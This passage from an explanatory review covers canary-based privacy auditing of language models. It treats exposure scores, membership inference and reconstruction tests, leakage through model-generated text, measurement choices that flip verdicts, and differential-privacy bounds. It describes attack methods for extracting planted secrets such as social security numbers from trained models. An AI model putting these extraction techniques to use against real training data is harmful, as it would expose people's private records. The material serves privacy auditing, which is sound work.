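Suppose the random part is a six-digit code, which has a million possible values. If the planted code ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 19.9 − 10.0, or roughly 10. Someone who tried the codes in the order the model ranks them would reach it on the thousandth guess, while guessing in random order would take about 500,000 guesses on average. Exposure is at its maximum, 19.9, when the planted code ranks first.

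Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, calculates that by chance, a code the model has never seen has a median exposure of 1 and a mean of about 1.44.

An attacker cannot always extract a secret with high exposure, because the maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates. Carlini and colleagues trained models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, an energy company whose messages a US regulator had published. They extracted three of the ten real credit card and social security numbers they tested, including a social security number with an estimated exposure of 32. They could not extract a card number with an exposure of 36, probably because there are about ten million times as many possible card numbers as social security numbers.

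Exposure also requires a list of equally likely alternatives, which auditors can write for a nine-digit number but not for a paragraph of a novel. They can also write one for some natural strings, such as the hashes and shortened web addresses already in training data. Rossi and colleagues point out that anyone can generate new strings in the same format as these, and so audit a finished model without planting anything.

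### Membership inference and reconstruction

Two common tests for leaks are membership inference, which checks whether a known text was in the training data, and reconstruction, which checks whether an attacker who has part of a text can get the rest from the model.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, ran both tests on Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 466,000 Enron emails, using a LoRA adapter. For each type of canary, they made 6,000 texts, planted half of them up to 30 times each and held back the rest. The main types were:

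- 60 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 260,000
- real Enron emails that were not otherwise in the training set
- 30 tokens from the start of a real email, followed by 30 that a model generated and the researchers selected for being moderately hard to predict (a perplexity of 28 to 110)
- new Enron-style emails that Gemma wrote at sampling temperatures between 0.8 and 3

A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely. At 0.8, the emails read normally. At 2, they begin sensibly and then become incoherent, and at 3 they are mostly fragments in many scripts.

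For membership inference, the researchers scored each text by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability:

score = log P(text) after fine-tuning − log P(text) before fine-tuning

Emails generated at high temperatures were the easiest to detect, however many copies the model had trained on. Random tokens look much like the emails generated at temperature 3, but they were harder to detect unless the model had trained on 30 copies.

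To test reconstruction, the researchers gave the model 50 tokens of a canary and compared the next ten tokens it produced with the true ones, counting a success if they differed by at most five edits. They subtracted the number of successes on held-back canaries to allow for endings the model could guess. Emails generated at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.5 scored highest, ahead of random tokens, real emails and the selected text.

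Predictable text is easier to reconstruct because the model has less of it to memorise. Membership inference, however, requires only a detectable rise in a text's probability, and unusual text has more room for a rise because its probability starts lower.

The result also depends on how many weights fine-tuning can change. Mitchell and colleagues repeated the membership test on a one-billion-parameter Gemma model with ten copies of each canary. With the smallest adapter, emails generated at temperatures of 0.8 and 1 were easiest to detect. With larger adapters, the temperature that made emails easiest to detect rose to 1.5 and then 2. When training could change every weight, the test detected random tokens perfectly.

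### Leaks through generated text

Some organisations fine-tune a model on private records and release only the text it generates. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) studied whether canaries also leak through this generated text. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on film reviews or news articles and had it generate a new dataset of the same size. They then compared an attacker who could query the model with one who saw only the generated text.

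These results are for canaries planted 12 times among the film reviews. Each figure is the probability that a planted text scores higher than a held-back one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Canary | Attack on the model | Attack on the generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Real reviews | 0.911 | 0.741 |
| Synthetic text that is hard to predict | 0.999 | 0.620 |

The strange canaries were easier to detect than the real reviews in the model, but harder to detect in its output. The real reviews were shorter (30 words instead of 50), which may have made them harder to detect in the model. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers varied only how predictable the synthetic text was. As the text became closer to random tokens, the attack on the model kept improving, while the attack on the generated text eventually fell to chance. A model asked for film reviews is unlikely to produce a random string, even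 one it has memorised.

Meeus and colleagues therefore designed canaries with a natural opening, which resembles text the model is likely to generate, and an odd ending, which is distinctive enough to memorise. The advantage was modest and uneven. Among film reviews, a 30-word natural opening raised the score for generated text from 0.673 to 0.760, slightly above the 0.741 for real reviews. Among news articles, a 20-word opening raised it from 0.692 to 0.716, but a ten-word opening lowered it to 0.646.

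The generated reviews contained little of the canaries word for word. On average, about 4.9 of a canary's four-word sequences appeared in the generated text when the canary was in the training data, compared with 4.1 when it was not. Most of the evidence came from small changes in how often words occurred together.

Mitchell and colleagues used a stronger attack, which trains another model on the generated text and tests that model for the original canaries. The table shows the share of planted canaries the attack detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of the held-back ones. Each planted canary had ten copies.

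| Canary | Share detected from generated emails |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 2.4% |
| Real emails | 12.3% |
| Real opening with a selected ending | 17.2% |
| Email written at temperature 0.8 | 17.2% |
| Email written at temperature 2 | 32.7% |
| Email written at temperature 3 | 24.3% |

Meeus and colleagues had used a simpler attack, which counts pairs of adjacent tokens. With that attack, detection was close to chance for every type of canary. The real openings with selected endings had the highest detection rate, at 1.8%. Which type of canary is most revealing therefore also depends on the attack.

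The two studies had different results for random tokens when the attacker can query the model. Meeus and colleagues found them the easiest to detect, while Mitchell and colleagues found them harder to detect than emails generated at high temperatures. Adapter differences may explain this, given how much adapter size mattered in the second study, but the models, data and numbers of canaries also differed.

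### Measurement choices that change the verdict

An auditor can reach opposite conclusions about the same secret by changing the context around it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to classify bank customers' queries. Each canary had a made-up customer name and a four-digit code, which the model had to include in its reply. They scored only the reply during training, not the customer's message.

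When the message also contained the code, median exposure stayed below 1.2 after 64 appearances, about the level for a code the model had never seen. Exposure reached its maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances when the researchers blanked out the code in the message. They hid the code during testing in both cases. A model that can copy the code from the message can predict it without memorising it.

If the test prompt contains the code, the model that learned to copy also answers correctly, and an auditor could mistake this for memory. When Schwarzschild and colleagues put a different code in the prompt, the model repeated that one instead. Ordinary pretraining probably protects less against memorisation, because the model also trains on the first appearance of a secret, when there is no earlier occurrence to copy.

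Timing and the other canaries also changed the results. In the experiments below, the code was missing from the message in both training and testing.

| Appearances of each code | Original set-up | Median exposure | Changed set-up | Median exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | First fifth of training, constant learning rate | 3.68 | Last fifth of training | 13.29 |
| 8 | First fifth of training, falling learning rate | 8.76 | Last fifth of training | 1.32 |
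| 4 | Every canary appears four times | 3.36 | Canaries appear different numbers of times | 13.29 |

Models memorise canaries that appear late in training better than earlier ones if the size of the training updates stays constant, but less well if the updates have shrunk by then. The effect of other canaries is a bigger concern for auditors, because a canary planted to measure one risk can change the measurement of another. The total number of canary appearances also differed in the comparison that found this effect, so the mix of canaries may not be the only cause.

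The choice of tokens to score also matters. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026) planted codes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that handles text and images, then trained it further on data without the codes and tested whether it had retained them. One of their measures was the average loss on the first 20 tokens of the reply, which began with fixed wording and ended before the last four tokens of the code.

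| Further training data | Change in loss, first 20 tokens | Change in loss, whole code | Codes recited exactly afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks using screenshots | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 88% |
| Refusals of harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 100% |

The model had recited every code before this further training. After training on the screenshot tasks, the damage was in the last token of the code, so the 20-token measure did not detect it. After training on the refusals, the same measure appeared to show some forgetting, but about 99% of the change was in the fixed wording.

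Exact recitation can also mislead. When Fan and colleagues allowed 16 attempts per code after the screenshot tasks, the model produced the right code in 58 of 60 cases. They chose these examples after seeing results from 34 set-ups, and two smaller models did not show the same pattern. The examples show that such errors happen, but not how common they are.

### Inferences that hold however the model stores text

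A leaked canary proves that the training procedure can leak at least that much about some text. The canary need not resemble real text, because one leaked example disproves a privacy guarantee that covers every example.

Jagielski expresses this minimum in terms of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one training example can affect the trained model. Its parameter ε is smaller when the limit is stricter. For any membership test, the limit requires:

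share of planted texts flagged / share of held-back texts flagged ≤ e^ε

Suppose the auditor flags every string with a lower loss than the median canary. This catches half of the canaries. If the median canary has exposure E, it also flags about 2^(−E) of the held-back strings. The ratio is then 2^(E−1), which gives:

ε ≥ (E − 1) × ln 2

A median exposure of 10 means ε is at least 6.2. If each canary had ten copies, the auditor has to divide this lower bound by ten, which gives 0.62. A real audit must also allow for sampling error.

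A low minimum estimate of leakage doesn't show that a model is safe, since a better canary might raise it. Mitchell and colleagues trained a model with a small amount of the random noise used in differential privacy, planting each canary once. Only their machine-written emails revealed leakage above the level they considered worrying, so an auditor who used only older types of canary, such as random tokens or real emails, would have missed it.

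Random canaries can also help estimate how readily a model memorises real secrets that look like them, even if it stores prose differently. For this estimate, the canaries must match the secrets in format, number of copies, timing and context. Format matters even among random strings, since Carlini and colleagues found that a model reading one character at a time was less prone to memorise random words than random digits. An auditor can check the estimate by comparing the exposure of natural identifiers with that of planted strings in the same model.

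### Inferences about prose and removal

It is unsafe to estimate how much prose a model will leak from how much it leaks of planted random strings. The model may store the two differently, and even if it stores both in the same components, prose is more predictable and takes fewer bits to memorise. The estimate can be too high or too low. Pretrained models usually need fewer repetitions to recite prose, so planted random strings may make recitation of prose look less likely than it is.

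Canaries built to be conspicuous can exaggerate the risk of memorisation for a typical web page. *Train Once, Answer All* planted several types of canary while training a version of OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens. Canaries with rare tokens leaked most, followed by model-written ones and then random ones. Among texts that appeared only once, the strongest signal came from those whose internal representations the researchers had marked with random noise. A standard loss-based test detected nothing in ordinary text.

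Canaries are also useful for testing removal methods, because the target is clear. If a method has removed a set of random codes, they should rank no higher than codes that were never in the data, with a median exposure of about 1. If their exposure remains well above that, the method has failed on those codes. Success on random codes is only weak evidence that the method would also remove prose, particularly since researchers have found random strings easier to remove than stories.

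Auditors who want to measure how models memorise prose need to plant prose and hold back comparable passages, as Wei and colleagues did with books. Machine-written passages avoid unknown near-copies, but models may not memorise them in the same way as human writing. In their attack on generated emails, Mitchell and colleagues detected more of the emails that Gemma had written at temperature 0.8 than of the real ones, although both read like ordinary office messages. They suggest that a model memorises text from its own distribution more easily.
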